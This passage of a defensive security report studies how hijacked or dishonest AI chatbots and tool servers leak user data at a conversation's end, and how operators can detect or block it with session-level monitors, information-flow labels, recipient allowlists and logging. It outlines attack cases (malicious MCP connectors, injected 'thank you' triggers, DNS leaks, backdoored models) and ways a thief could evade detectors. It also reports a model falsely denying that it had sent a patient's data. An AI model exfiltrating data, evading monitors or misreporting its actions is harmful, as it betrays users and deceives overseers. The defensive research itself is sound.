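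Pinning a tool's description doesn't stop the supplier from changing the code behind it. *MCP-38* lists several ways to do this, including a new version, a compromised component, and a switch to a different server address. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp to a clean version it had tested would have kept that version until someone chose to update. Pinning the version works only for software that the company runs itself, because the supplier of a remote server can replace the code at any time.

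*ETDI* (2025) proposes stronger checks of a tool's identity and integrity, partly because an impostor can now copy a trusted tool's name, description and claimed supplier exactly. These checks would help against impostors and unannounced changes, but a tool from a supplier who was dishonest from the start would still pass under its real name.

Invariant Labs also warns that a malicious server can limit its attack to a short period or a chosen group of users. A test account might then receive the harmless description every time, even if the tester restarts the server many times. The application should therefore compare the tool's description with the approved version each time a customer's session connects, and run the long conversations again whenever the description changes.

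## Detecting it while conversations are running

Test conversations can't cover everything customers do, so the operator also has to monitor live sessions. (This kind of monitoring doesn't protect anyone from a dishonest operator.)

### Why checking one message at a time fails

A message-level detector examines each message without any record of earlier ones. In Dana's conversation about her hospital bill, it would find one detail at a time, from her name at turn 3 to her diagnosis at turn 6. She has an obvious reason to give each one, because she is asking for help with a letter, financial aid and an insurance appeal. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that people often disclose sensitive details when they ask for medical advice or draft emails. A detector that flagged every such message would therefore raise alarms constantly. There is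 no suspicious outbound request before turn 10, and Dana's message at that turn contains only her thanks.

When the chatbot sends the request, a message-level detector may find a name and a diagnosis in it. But an appeal letter that Dana had asked the chatbot to email would contain both too, so the detector needs the earlier turns to distinguish the theft from the letter.

Standard software for preventing data leaks has a similar weakness. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), it works when a leak has recognizable contents or breaks a rule at the edge of the network, but a hijacked agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools) may send the data over a legitimate encrypted connection. The defender then has to judge whether the agent should have made the request.

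*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines sessions that message-level detectors miss. It uses a risk score *g* for each turn alone and a score *G* that also takes earlier turns into account. A harmful session fits the definition if *g* stays below its alarm threshold at every turn but *G* reaches its own threshold at some point.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared the two approaches on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, in which an attacker tried to extract a secret credential, such as a password, a little at a time over four to eight turns. Llama Guard, a safety filter that checked each turn separately, detected 12% of the attacks. A check for planted fake credentials detected 6%, and a search for exact text detected none. A running score for the whole conversation detected 90%, on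 average by turn 9, with no false blocks. The test was small, and the only innocent material the paper describes is 1,000 prompts, so it gives little evidence about false alarms in long, honest conversations.

A slow leak is also the reverse of delayed sending, in which the chatbot sends everything at once. The running score adds up what the chatbot gives away at each turn, and the system blocks the conversation when the score reaches 10 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). The score rises by at most about 4.1 bits per turn, so a chatbot that sends everything in one turn would never reach the limit. Chauhan and Revankar leave large single leaks to other parts of their system, which doesn't yet cover tool-call arguments. To catch delayed sending, a detector has to keep track of what the user has disclosed, even while nothing is leaking.

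### How a conversation-level detector works

The detector starts with a running list of the sensitive details in the session. The list in *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) records each detail's type, its exact text and the turn where it first appeared.

Next, the detector scores the combination. Panjwani gives each type of detail a weight, *w*, for how much it reveals by itself. The score after each turn is the sum of *w* × (1 + 0.3*k*) over all types on the list, where *k* is the number of other types on it. A new detail therefore adds its own weight and also increases the contribution of every earlier one. Dana's conversation would score as follows:

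| Turn | New detail | Score for that turn alone | Score for the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Name | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Town | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| 5 | Employer | 0.30 | 2.24 |
| 6 | Diagnosis | 0.85 | 4.28 |

Panjwani's main threshold is 2.0. No single turn scores close to that, but the conversation's score passes it at turn 5. The last digits of the user's card add nothing to the score because the weights cover only full card numbers.

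Dana's conversation would get the same high score with an honest chatbot, so a high score isn't evidence of theft. All four of Panjwani's synthetic test conversations passed the threshold by turn 5, and the paper includes none that should have stayed below it, so we don't know how often ordinary conversations pass it. Panjwani uses the score to decide when to replace real details with invented ones before the text goes to an outside model. For detecting theft, the score is better used to choose which sessions' outbound requests to inspect closely.

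The list will contain mistakes. Panjwani's software detects only explicit details, so it would miss a workplace that the user describes but doesn't name. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, software sometimes counted more names in harmless conversations than in harmful ones, because the harmless ones mentioned historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. A list that records whom each detail is about would avoid this second kind of mistake.

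Finally, the detector compares each outbound request with the list. It records which details the request contains, which turns they came from, who will receive them and what the user had asked for. It examines the requests rather than the chatbot's replies because replies can look normal during a leak, as *Silent Egress* (2026) also found. AScope, a detector described in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026), works similarly. It extracts sensitive items from each interaction, and when an agent emails them to an unknown outside address, it traces the chain of calls that led to the email.

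Exact matching isn't enough for this comparison. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of privacy leaks in systems with several agents, searching for fixed patterns raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. In a test on 1,000 passages, a language model that judged the meaning of the text missed 7.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages.

Even a perfect comparison only shows that a request contains personal data, which legitimate tools often need. *ContextLeak* (2026) warns that strict filtering of tool arguments can break useful functions for this reason. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) specifies which details each tool may receive and measures, among other things, the share of tool calls that contain at least one forbidden detail. This measure works for chatbots that leak repeatedly, but a chatbot that sends all its stolen data in one call out of twenty scores only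 5%, while a careless one that includes an unnecessary postcode in every other call scores 50%. The number of forbidden details in a single call is more useful for detecting delayed sending.

### Signals of delayed sending

Four features of a request make delayed sending more likely, though each can have an innocent cause and a thief can hide each one.

| Signal | Innocent cause | What would hide it |
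|---|---|---|
| The request comes shortly after a farewell or closing event | The application saves a summary, sends a bill or asks for feedback | Sending somewhat earlier, or hours later |
| Nothing the user asked for needs the request | Routine analytics, backups or memory updates | Adding the data to a request the user did ask for |
| The contents come from many earlier turns | A letter, a support ticket or a handover to a human adviser | Sending fewer details, or rewording them |
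| The session has not contacted this recipient before | The user's first email to someone, or a newly opened web page | Using a familiar service, or contacting the recipient earlier with something harmless |

Suppose Dana asks the chatbot at turn 10 to email the finished appeal to her insurer, and thanks it in the same message. The email has three of the four signals because it follows a farewell, draws on many turns and goes to a new recipient. It differs from theft only because she asked for it. An outgoing request that no task needs is therefore the most informative signal, but also the hardest for software to judge, because it depends on what the user wanted.

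*MCP-38* describes thefts that combine small pieces of data, where each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft. A detector should therefore weigh the signals together rather than raise an alarm for any one of them.

Hiding the signals also has drawbacks for the thief. A thief who sends the data earlier misses whatever the user discloses later. Adding data to a requested email works only if the user requests one. An injected instruction can't delay sending the data for a few hours on its own, so the thief would need a tool to hold it. If that tool runs on someone else's server, passing the data to it is an outbound request that the detector can check.

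### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 50 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. That gives 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 4.3% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the operator needs about 22 reviewers working eight-hour days.

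Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of intrusion detectors. The same is true here. Catching all 50 malicious sessions would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. A detector that catches 90% of malicious sessions could flag only about one honest session in 22,000 if half its alarms are to be real.

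The operator can greatly reduce false alarms by running the detector on fewer sessions. Suppose 2,000 sessions a day end with a transfer of user data to a recipient that isn't on the operator's approved list, and all 50 malicious sessions are among them. The same detector would then raise 45 true alarms and about two false ones. About 96% of the alarms would be real, and one person could review all 47 in a day.

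This result depends heavily on the thieves using unlisted recipients. If only 25 of the 50 thefts used them, about 92% of the alarms would still be real, but the detector would catch only 22 or 23 of the 50 thefts. An operator who looked only at the accuracy of the alarms would hardly notice the difference. The operator should therefore also check a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm, even though most of these checks will find nothing.

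The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally accurate on the selected sessions. It probably wouldn't be, because a legitimate transfer of user data at the end of a conversation looks a lot like theft.

### How accurate current detectors are

Published false-alarm rates are much higher than 0.1%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that examine records of agents' actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test samples, and no evaluation tried a lower share. The researchers then tested several detectors on two collections of agent sessions, AgentDrift and AgentDojo, with each session scored after it had finished.

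One of them, AlignmentCheck, comes from Meta's LlamaFirewall software. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. This is close to checking whether any task needs the request. The table also includes *SpecGuard* (2026), a conversation-level detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. The last column applies each detector's rates to the service with 50 malicious sessions in a million, where the imagined detector raised 23 alarms for each real theft.

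| Detector | Test material | Attacks detected | False alarms | Alarms per real theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | About 5,000 |
| Model that uses the order of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | About 1,300 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | About 3,800 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | About 860 |
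| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | About 7,200 |
| *SpecGuard* | Jailbreak conversations | 97.6% | 6.7% | About 1,400 |

None of these detectors could usefully monitor every session. They do better on the 2,000 sessions that end with a transfer to an unlisted recipient. If AlignmentCheck with Claude performed as it did on AgentDojo, it would raise 44 true alarms and 74 false ones, so 37% of its alarms would be real. If it performed as it did on AgentDrift, only about 7% would be real. The lower figure may be closer to what an operator would see, because more than a quarter of the innocent AgentDrift sessions in the test were designed to resemble attacks. The simple statistical model flagged 39% of those sessions, compared with 12% of ordinary innocent ones.

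*SpecGuard* offers some support for tracking the whole conversation. On jailbreak conversations, a filter called SelfDefend detected 68.2% with 11.5% false alarms. But jailbreaks happen in the messages between the user and chatbot, so these rates may not apply to data theft hidden in a tool call.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) contains 12,536 agent sessions generated by a language model, with a label on every step. Some sessions include attacks that resemble delayed sending. In these "delayed execution" attacks, the agent receives an injected instruction, continues the user's task, takes one step for the attacker and then returns to the task. A simple detector based on surface features found 88.0% of the attacks that took over the rest of the session, but only 23.1% of the delayed ones.

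*DriftNet* (2026), by the same two researchers, detected 93.2% of 117 delayed executions by examining the sequence of steps, compared with 17.1% for the simple detector on the same sessions. This is probably the best published result on delayed attacks. However, AgentDrift sessions average fewer than six steps, and none ends with the delayed attack, because the agent always returns to the user's task afterwards.

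It is also unclear whether the result would hold on other data. Abbasi and colleagues built their own version of DriftNet, trained it on AgentDrift, and measured how often it scored a random attacked session above a random honest one. Guessing would give 50%. It scored 99.8% on AgentDrift but only 48.1% on AgentDojo, and every other detector they trained on AgentDrift did about as badly on AgentDojo.

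This is probably because the detectors had learned quirks of the training data. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the innocent sessions used for training but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, which hadn't been trained on either collection, reached about 93% on AgentDojo. New tools also cause false alarms. Hiding the names of all the tools raised the simple statistical model's false-alarm rate from 19% to 66%. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on its own traffic and repeat the measurement whenever it adds tools.

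Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found that detectors work much better when they use the contents of tool calls. Detectors that used only the tools' names, the lengths of responses and a rough fingerprint of the arguments reached about 64% accuracy. Those that used the full arguments and responses reached 89% or more by the same measure. Detectors without the contents had appeared to reach 90% when the training and test sessions shared the same tasks, because they had learned which tools went with which task.

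Zavrak's higher figures may also be too optimistic. The honest sessions in the main test came from eight language models, while the attacks all came from one, so a detector could have partly learned to recognize that model rather than the attacks.

### Lessons from slow leaks on computer networks

Network defenders have long dealt with malware that sends out very little data at a time. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) describes a method for DNS lookups, the channel that Check Point used to get data out of ChatGPT. The method groups lookups by domain over a period long enough for a slow leak to build up. It detected simulations of known slow malware with a false-alarm rate under 0.002%. That rate isn't comparable with the 0.1% for sessions, because the method classifies domains rather than conversations.

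Grouping requests by destination may work even better across users than within one session. A thief who waits until the end sends only one request per conversation, so there is no repetition to find in Dana's session. But if the same address receives a request at the end of 50 conversations a day, from users with nothing else in common, the pattern is easy to notice. The thief could avoid this by using a different address for each victim, which takes more work, or by sending the data through a popular service, where legitimate traffic would hide it.

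Timing is a bigger problem. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) points out that analyzing logs afterwards lets a lot of data escape before anyone identifies the attack. If the data leaks slowly, the defender may still be able to stop the rest from escaping. With delayed sending, the first request may contain everything, so an alarm a minute later can help future users but not Dana. To protect her, the application has to hold a suspicious request until the check is complete. Holding only transfers of listed details to unfamiliar recipients would delay relatively few people.

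### Logging after the user has gone

The operator also has to keep recording after the user closes the tab, because an idle timeout or an attack like Reprompt can still send data then. If the log stops when Dana closes the window, it will show an ordinary conversation and no theft.

Each recorded request needs a conversation identifier and the times of the user's last message and any closing event. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a strange request at 3 a.m. can't connect it with a chat that ended at 11 p.m. The application has to supply this identifier because MCP doesn't.

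The detector also has to keep the list of disclosed details after the conversation ends, so it can check later requests against it. Panjwani's system discards its table of real and invented details when the session ends. This is good for privacy, but a detector that did the same could not recognize Dana's details an hour later. Chauhan and Revankar note that an attacker can also reset a running score by starting a new session, unless the operator stores the score across sessions.

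Later analysis can be difficult even with complete logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models searched computer audit logs for signs of exfiltration. One of Google's Gemini 2.5 models found all four cases when the log was split into pieces of 1,000 lines, but only two with pieces of 500, 2,000 or 4,000 lines. Four cases are too few to recommend a particular size, but splitting the log could make delayed sending especially hard to detect, because the disclosures and the transfer may fall in different pieces.

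These logs are cheap to store but create a serious privacy risk. At the 36,000 bytes assumed earlier for a long conversation, a million sessions a day take up about 36 gigabytes. The logs contain the personal data a thief would want, and the running list is even more convenient because it already gathers each user's details into a profile. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) rates health-privacy risk in ChatGPT conversations from 1 to 5, and puts medical details that involve a specific hospital at 4, or "high risk". Dana's conversation would probably score at least a 4.

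A chatbot may leak its own logs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent whose software saved every tool call to a file without removing secrets. When someone later asked which calls the agent had made, it opened the file and repeated passwords and other credentials from earlier tasks. Security logs should therefore be somewhere the chatbot's tools can't reach.

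The operator could also store less by keeping the full contents of only the 2,000 suspicious transfers a day and, for other sessions, just the time, recipient and size of each request. That would keep the contents of 99.8% of sessions out of the security log. But if the detector missed a theft, an investigator would have only the kind of information that performed poorly in Zavrak's tests.

As a compromise, the operator could replace each disclosed detail with a fingerprint, a code computed from the text with a secret key. The detector can then check whether a later request contains "Harlan Freight" without storing the name. The key protects short details, which are easy to guess. The last four digits of a card have only 10,000 possible values, so without a key anyone could compute all their fingerprints in moments. But fingerprints match only exact text, so they would miss a request that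 describes Dana's employer as a freight company in Millbrook. The operator could keep the readable list for a day or two, to cover most delayed transfers, and only the fingerprints after that.

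## Tracing data to outbound requests and restricting what may leave

A detector that looks for signs of theft can miss a request that a careful thief has disguised. An application can instead decide in advance who may receive each piece of data and refuse any request that breaks these rules. The general method is called information-flow control. The application labels data, copies the labels to anything made from that data, and checks them before sending anything out. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the method to Denning's 1976 work.

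### How labels work

Suppose the application gives each of Dana's details a label that lists the outside parties allowed to receive it.

| Detail | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Name | Hospital, insurer |
| Town | Hospital, insurer |
| Employer | Insurer |
| Diagnosis | Hospital, insurer |
| Card problem | Hospital |

When the chatbot combines details, the result may go only to a party on every detail's list of allowed recipients. A letter with her name, employer and diagnosis can go to the insurer but not to the hospital. A profile with all five details can't go to anyone, because no party is on the lists for both her employer and her card. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this rule in FIDES, a Microsoft system for agents that call tools.

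FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted text becomes untrusted. If the chatbot reads a web page with a hidden instruction, the application can refuse to send an email the model writes afterward.

The rule compares the data's label with the recipient, regardless of when the request is made. If the application would refuse to send Dana's diagnosis to an unfamiliar server at turn 6, it will also refuse at turn 10 or hours later. Waiting to send a complete profile can make refusal more likely, because the profile's label is at least as strict as the label on any single detail in it.

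This holds only if the labels stay attached to data when it is stored. Otherwise a tool could save the diagnosis to a file at turn 6 and read it back at turn 10, and it would be treated as harmless new text. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor between an agent and the outside world, and requires that anything the agent stores inherit the labels of everything it has read so far, even across sessions. The check must also cover every route by which data can leave. ChatGPT's domain lookups, for example, carried data out because no check treated them as a transfer.

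### How language models blur the labels

It is easy to trace a name that an ordinary program copies from one place to another. A language model reads its whole context window and writes new text, and *Kairos* describes tracking single values through that process as an open problem. The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes with the combined labels of everything in the window. By turn 10 that combined label allows no recipient, so the application would refuse to send even the appeal letter Dana asked for, although the letter doesn't mention her card.

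*Sightline* (2026) calls these unnecessary restrictions label creep. Its method estimates which inputs influenced a result and keeps only their labels. In a test with a rule against untrusted data, it blocked all 34 attack calls. This is encouraging, but how strictly the rule applies now depends on an estimate. *Kairos* instead searches each request for known sensitive values, which would presumably miss a diagnosis the model had reworded.

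*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action indirectly, and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases with no real flow of data. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, missed 3 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 1 of the 140. But it wrongly flagged all 14 cases designed to confuse it with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES wrongly flagged 9 of them. A summary of a long conversation may well resemble those 14 cases, since it draws on many messages about the same subject.

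By design, FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent puts into a request, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If a chatbot calls a certain tool only when the user is ill, even an empty call tells the supplier that the user is ill. To prevent this, the application would have to refuse most calls to outside tools once the chatbot had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

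A more basic problem for Dana is that FIDES mainly protects secrets that tools retrieve, such as emails and database records, and treats the user's own messages as public by default. The rule would therefore let her diagnosis be sent anywhere. An operator can change the default, and could base the labels on a conversation-level detector's list of disclosed details, but any detail missing from that list would be sent without a label.

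### Systems for agents that call tools

CaMeL, also from 2025, uses two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets which tools may run and in what order. The second processes the outside text but can't call tools. The application runs the program, records where each value came from, and can check every tool call against rules before it runs. Instructions injected into a web page may corrupt a summary, but they can't add a step that emails the summary to a stranger.

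FIDES has one planning model and hides data from it selectively. When a tool returns data that would make the label on the planning model's context more restrictive, the application stores the data and shows the planning model a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the data, or ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about it. A policy may let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer, since an answer that short is unlikely to carry an instruction.

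At least two systems from 2026 extend the approach. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a web browser. Website owners mark which parts of a page are private and who may receive them, so that a saved card number, for example, can go only to the shop that holds it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When necessary, a separate model that isn't given the conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records, so FlowSeal can detect reworded details without restricting everything the chatbot writes.

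| System | Test | Attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Five models, in systems of several agents | 0.2% succeeded, against 12.9% without it | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed, or 13.4 fewer with the two strongest models |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, in four simulated settings | None succeeded, against 152 without protection | 41% to 59% completed, against 70% to 99% |
| SPIDES | Five models, on 28 linked websites | None succeeded | 67.1% to 86.1% completed |
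| FlowSeal | Three models, questioned by outsiders | 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked | 72.4% completed, against 75.9% with the best other defense |

The CaMeL figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who measured attacks and ordinary tasks on different benchmarks. The 12.9% success rate is an average across models that differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might. CaMeL's task performance was 21.6 points lower than an unprotected agent's, so *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) looks too generous in describing the two as comparable. The loss seems to shrink as models improve.

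Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive data, so their results measure the benefit of a fixed plan, not of labels on private details.

In every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL, one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent treated that text as the user's words. Sending such text through a separate channel stopped these attacks but reduced task completion by about three more percentage points. A chatbot might have the same weakness between turns. If the planning model at turn 10 rereads a reply that quotes the web page from turn 7, the injected text reaches the model.

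In the FIDES test, hiding data without checking any rules still let 21 attacks succeed, so the check at the moment of sending matters. But the check also reduced task completion from about 82% to 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. Many of the failures were intended refusals, such as in banking tasks where the user told the agent to follow instructions in a file. The drop was smaller with better models. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

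SPIDES passed a harsher test, in which the attacker chose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. But it relies on website owners to mark untrusted and private content. It treats anything unmarked on a site the user trusts as trusted and public, so it wouldn't protect Dana's bill if her hospital hadn't marked it as private.

FlowSeal lost little usefulness, but its evaluation excluded prompt injection and assumed an honest agent and honest tools. None of the four evaluations appears to have included an attack that waits until the end of a conversation to send data, so the case for using these systems against such attacks rests only on how they work.

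### Lists of permitted recipients

Information-flow control requires labels on everything, so many operators will want something simpler. Zhang and Pei recommend several restrictions against attacks like their own, including a list of approved hosts (the computers a tool may contact), but they do not test them.

A list of approved domains is easy to enforce and, like a label, works whenever the data is sent. But an approved service may pass data on to anyone who has an account there. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a collection of notes by the software developer Simon Willison, contains several examples. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections only to listed domains, but these included Anthropic's own, where researchers could have files uploaded to an attacker's account. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, which store whatever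 people submit. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, so researchers registered it.

A useful list therefore has to name the account or mailbox, not just the domain, and someone has to keep it up to date. Dana's chatbot might be allowed to email her hospital's billing office but not every address the same mail service can reach.

Anthropic also restricts the full web address. Claude's page-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, so the model couldn't build an address from private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and an attacker's page could contain one link for each letter, much like ZombieAgent's list of addresses. Paul's attack on Claude's memory used this gap, which Anthropic has since closed.

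### Limits on size and randomness

Zhang and Pei also suggest limiting how much data a tool may send and how random the values in web addresses may be. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each character in the text. Random text in Base64, which uses 64 characters, approaches 6 bits per character, while English letters average a little over 4. A high value can therefore be a sign of encoded data.

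An entropy check can't reveal data sent in plain words. A search for "Dana Whitlock Millbrook Crohn's" looks no more random than any other search, while the login codes in many legitimate addresses look very random. The check also wouldn't catch a thief who sends one letter at a time, because a single character has an entropy of zero. A quota on the total sent would work better against that method, but Dana's 77-byte list, sent once, would stay well within it. These limits are useful against bulky or repeated leaks, but they are among the weaker defenses against delayed sending.

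### Keeping memory and network tools apart

The third restriction would stop a single chain of tool calls from both reading stored memory and contacting an arbitrary server, unless the chain has special permission. This would block Back-Reveal's usual sequence, but it wouldn't protect what Dana has said in the current conversation, which the model can read without a memory tool. To protect those details, the application would have to treat the conversation as private memory, and the chatbot would lose unrestricted access to the network from turn 3.

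*AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of agents' privacy, sorts tools into those that find records, those that return their contents and those that send something, and checks only the last group. The sending tools have separate fields for the recipient and the content, which makes the check simpler. This division works for that curated set of tools, but in a general chatbot, a web search both retrieves information and sends the user's words to a search company.

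A dishonest tool can also collect details quietly over many calls. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a defense for tools that the operator hosts, in which each copy of a tool starts without any user data. Anything an earlier copy kept only in its own memory is gone, so the tool can't accumulate Dana's details there until she leaves. The operator can't do this to a tool on someone else's server and can only assume worst-case labels for that tool's replies, which makes the tool less useful.

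The malicious email connector postmark-mcp would probably have passed most of these checks, because the tool call named the right recipient and the connection presumably went to the genuine mail service. Only a check on the finished email could have found the hidden copy the connector added.

### Asking the user for permission

SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that breaks its rules, and many chatbots ask before using certain tools. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can trick people into approving. Zverev and colleagues compared systems with a limit of eight approvals. In Dana's conversation, eight requests would be nearly one per turn, and she would probably stop reading them closely.

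Delayed sending makes this worse because the request for permission appears when the user is finishing. Dana may already have closed her laptop, or she may click "yes" just to dismiss the message. An application should treat silence as a refusal, hold the data, and tell her about it the next time she logs in.

A better time to ask is when she names a recipient. If she approves the hospital when she asks for the letter at turn 3, the application can add the hospital to the letter's label. It then needs to interrupt her at turn 10 only if the chatbot tries to contact someone she never mentioned. Such interruptions should be rare enough that she pays attention to them.

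*AOHP* (2026), a design that builds agent controls into a device's operating system, shows the user each request's source, purpose, destination and consequences. Dana might read that the chatbot is asking to send her diagnosis and employer to a server she has never used. The application should write this message from its own records and show the full contents of the transfer, because the model may describe the transfer wrongly, as ChatGPT did when it denied having sent a patient's data.

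### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Some ChatGPT users can turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that blocks most of the ways data could leave a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to saved copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary replies, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network.

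On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks connected-app actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable any app they don't trust, or any action that writes data where an attacker might see it. It considers reading from a trusted app a lower but not negligible risk.

The setting is meant to block an injected instruction that waits for the user's thanks from sending anything when the thanks arrive, though ChatGPT can still read the instruction. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that this works. Check Point found a flaw in the protection, which OpenAI fixed on September 18, 2026. The Hacker News reported the flaw in November.

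Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. An attack in a later, unprotected chat might therefore reach details that ChatGPT saved during a protected one. Someone who uses Lockdown Mode for sensitive conversations should probably review the saved memories before turning it off.

### Which thieves each measure can stop

| Measure | Dishonest tool supplier | Writer of injected text | Supplier of a backdoored model |
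|---|---|---|---|
| Labels checked against recipients | Limits what the supplier receives, but not what it does with it | Yes, if the user's details have labels | Probably, because the check runs outside the model |
| A plan fixed before the model reads outside text | Not if the instruction is in the tool's description | Mostly | No, because the model writes the plan |
| List of permitted recipients | Not if the supplier is on the list | Yes, unless a listed service can pass data on | Same as for injected text |
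| Limits on size and randomness | Only bulky or encoded data | Only bulky or encoded data | Only bulky or encoded data |
| Separate memory and network tools | Protects stored memory only | Protects stored memory only | Protects stored memory only |
| User confirmation | Only if the message shows what the tool will receive | If the user is present and reads it | If the user is present and reads it |
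| Lockdown Mode | Partly, depending on which apps remain available | Mostly | Does not apply, since OpenAI supplies the model |

CaMeL and FIDES both trust tool descriptions. The Trail of Bits demonstration put its "thank you" instruction in a tool description, so a fixed plan might have included the theft. A label on Dana's details would still have stopped the conversation from reaching the supplier's server. Checking labels against recipients therefore looks like the strongest of these measures against delayed sending, and a carefully maintained list of recipients is the best simple substitute.

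These defenses don't constrain a dishonest operator if they run inside the operator's own application, because the operator writes the rules and already has the conversation. Only something outside the operator's control can limit what the operator receives. *AOHP*, for instance, has the operating system replace private text with references before an agent sees it. But a chatbot can't give Dana good advice about her Crohn's disease without knowing she has it, so she would still have to trust someone with the diagnosis.

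## Deciding whether a transfer at the end of a conversation is theft

Many honest companies send a conversation somewhere when it ends. On the network, such a transfer looks much like theft because it follows a closing event, uses data from every turn and does nothing the user asked for. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out who receives the data and why.

### Ordinary transfers that look like theft

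Voice agents, which are chatbots that talk on the phone, routinely send the whole conversation after a call. ElevenLabs' *Post-call webhooks* describes how one platform does this with webhooks, which are automatic messages from a company's server to an address that a customer has chosen. After a call, ElevenLabs can send the business that runs the agent a full transcript, a summary, and details such as the length of the call. A separate message can carry a recording of the whole call in Base64, the same encoding that one malicious browser extension used for its uploads.

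Other platforms also send data when a conversation ends. Smallest AI's *post-conversation* describes a message containing the transcript, a link to the recording and all the agent's variables from the conversation. Vapi's *End of call transcript* recommends an end-of-call report for businesses that don't want updates during the call. Waiting until the end is therefore not suspicious in itself, since a transcript is complete only when the call is over.

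Companies also keep transcripts as support records. Salesforce's *Create a Transcript* describes software that shows a call's text to the company's representative during the call and stores it. Chatbots also save summaries to memory. Claude does this once a day, so a transfer hours after the user has left may be routine.

Analytics is harder to judge because the data may go to a company the user has never heard of. The webhooks described in Agora's *Handle webhook* send conversation histories to the client's own server, for analytics among other purposes. But Agnost AI, an analytics company, accepts Vapi's full end-of-call reports. Vapi sends each report to only one address, so Agnost AI tells businesses that already receive the reports on their own server to forward them from there. Someone who checked only the Vapi settings would see the business's server but not the analytics company that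 also receives the transcripts.

### What 42 chatbot platforms sent to trackers

A chatbot's web page can also send data directly to outside companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 that specialize in education, health or law. It found that 21 of the 42 platforms passed conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine passed users' exact prompts. A tracker is an outside company's code that records what visitors do on a website, usually for advertising or analytics. Both totals seem to count iAsk twice, because its companion mode has a separate entry, so the correct totals are probably 20 and eight.

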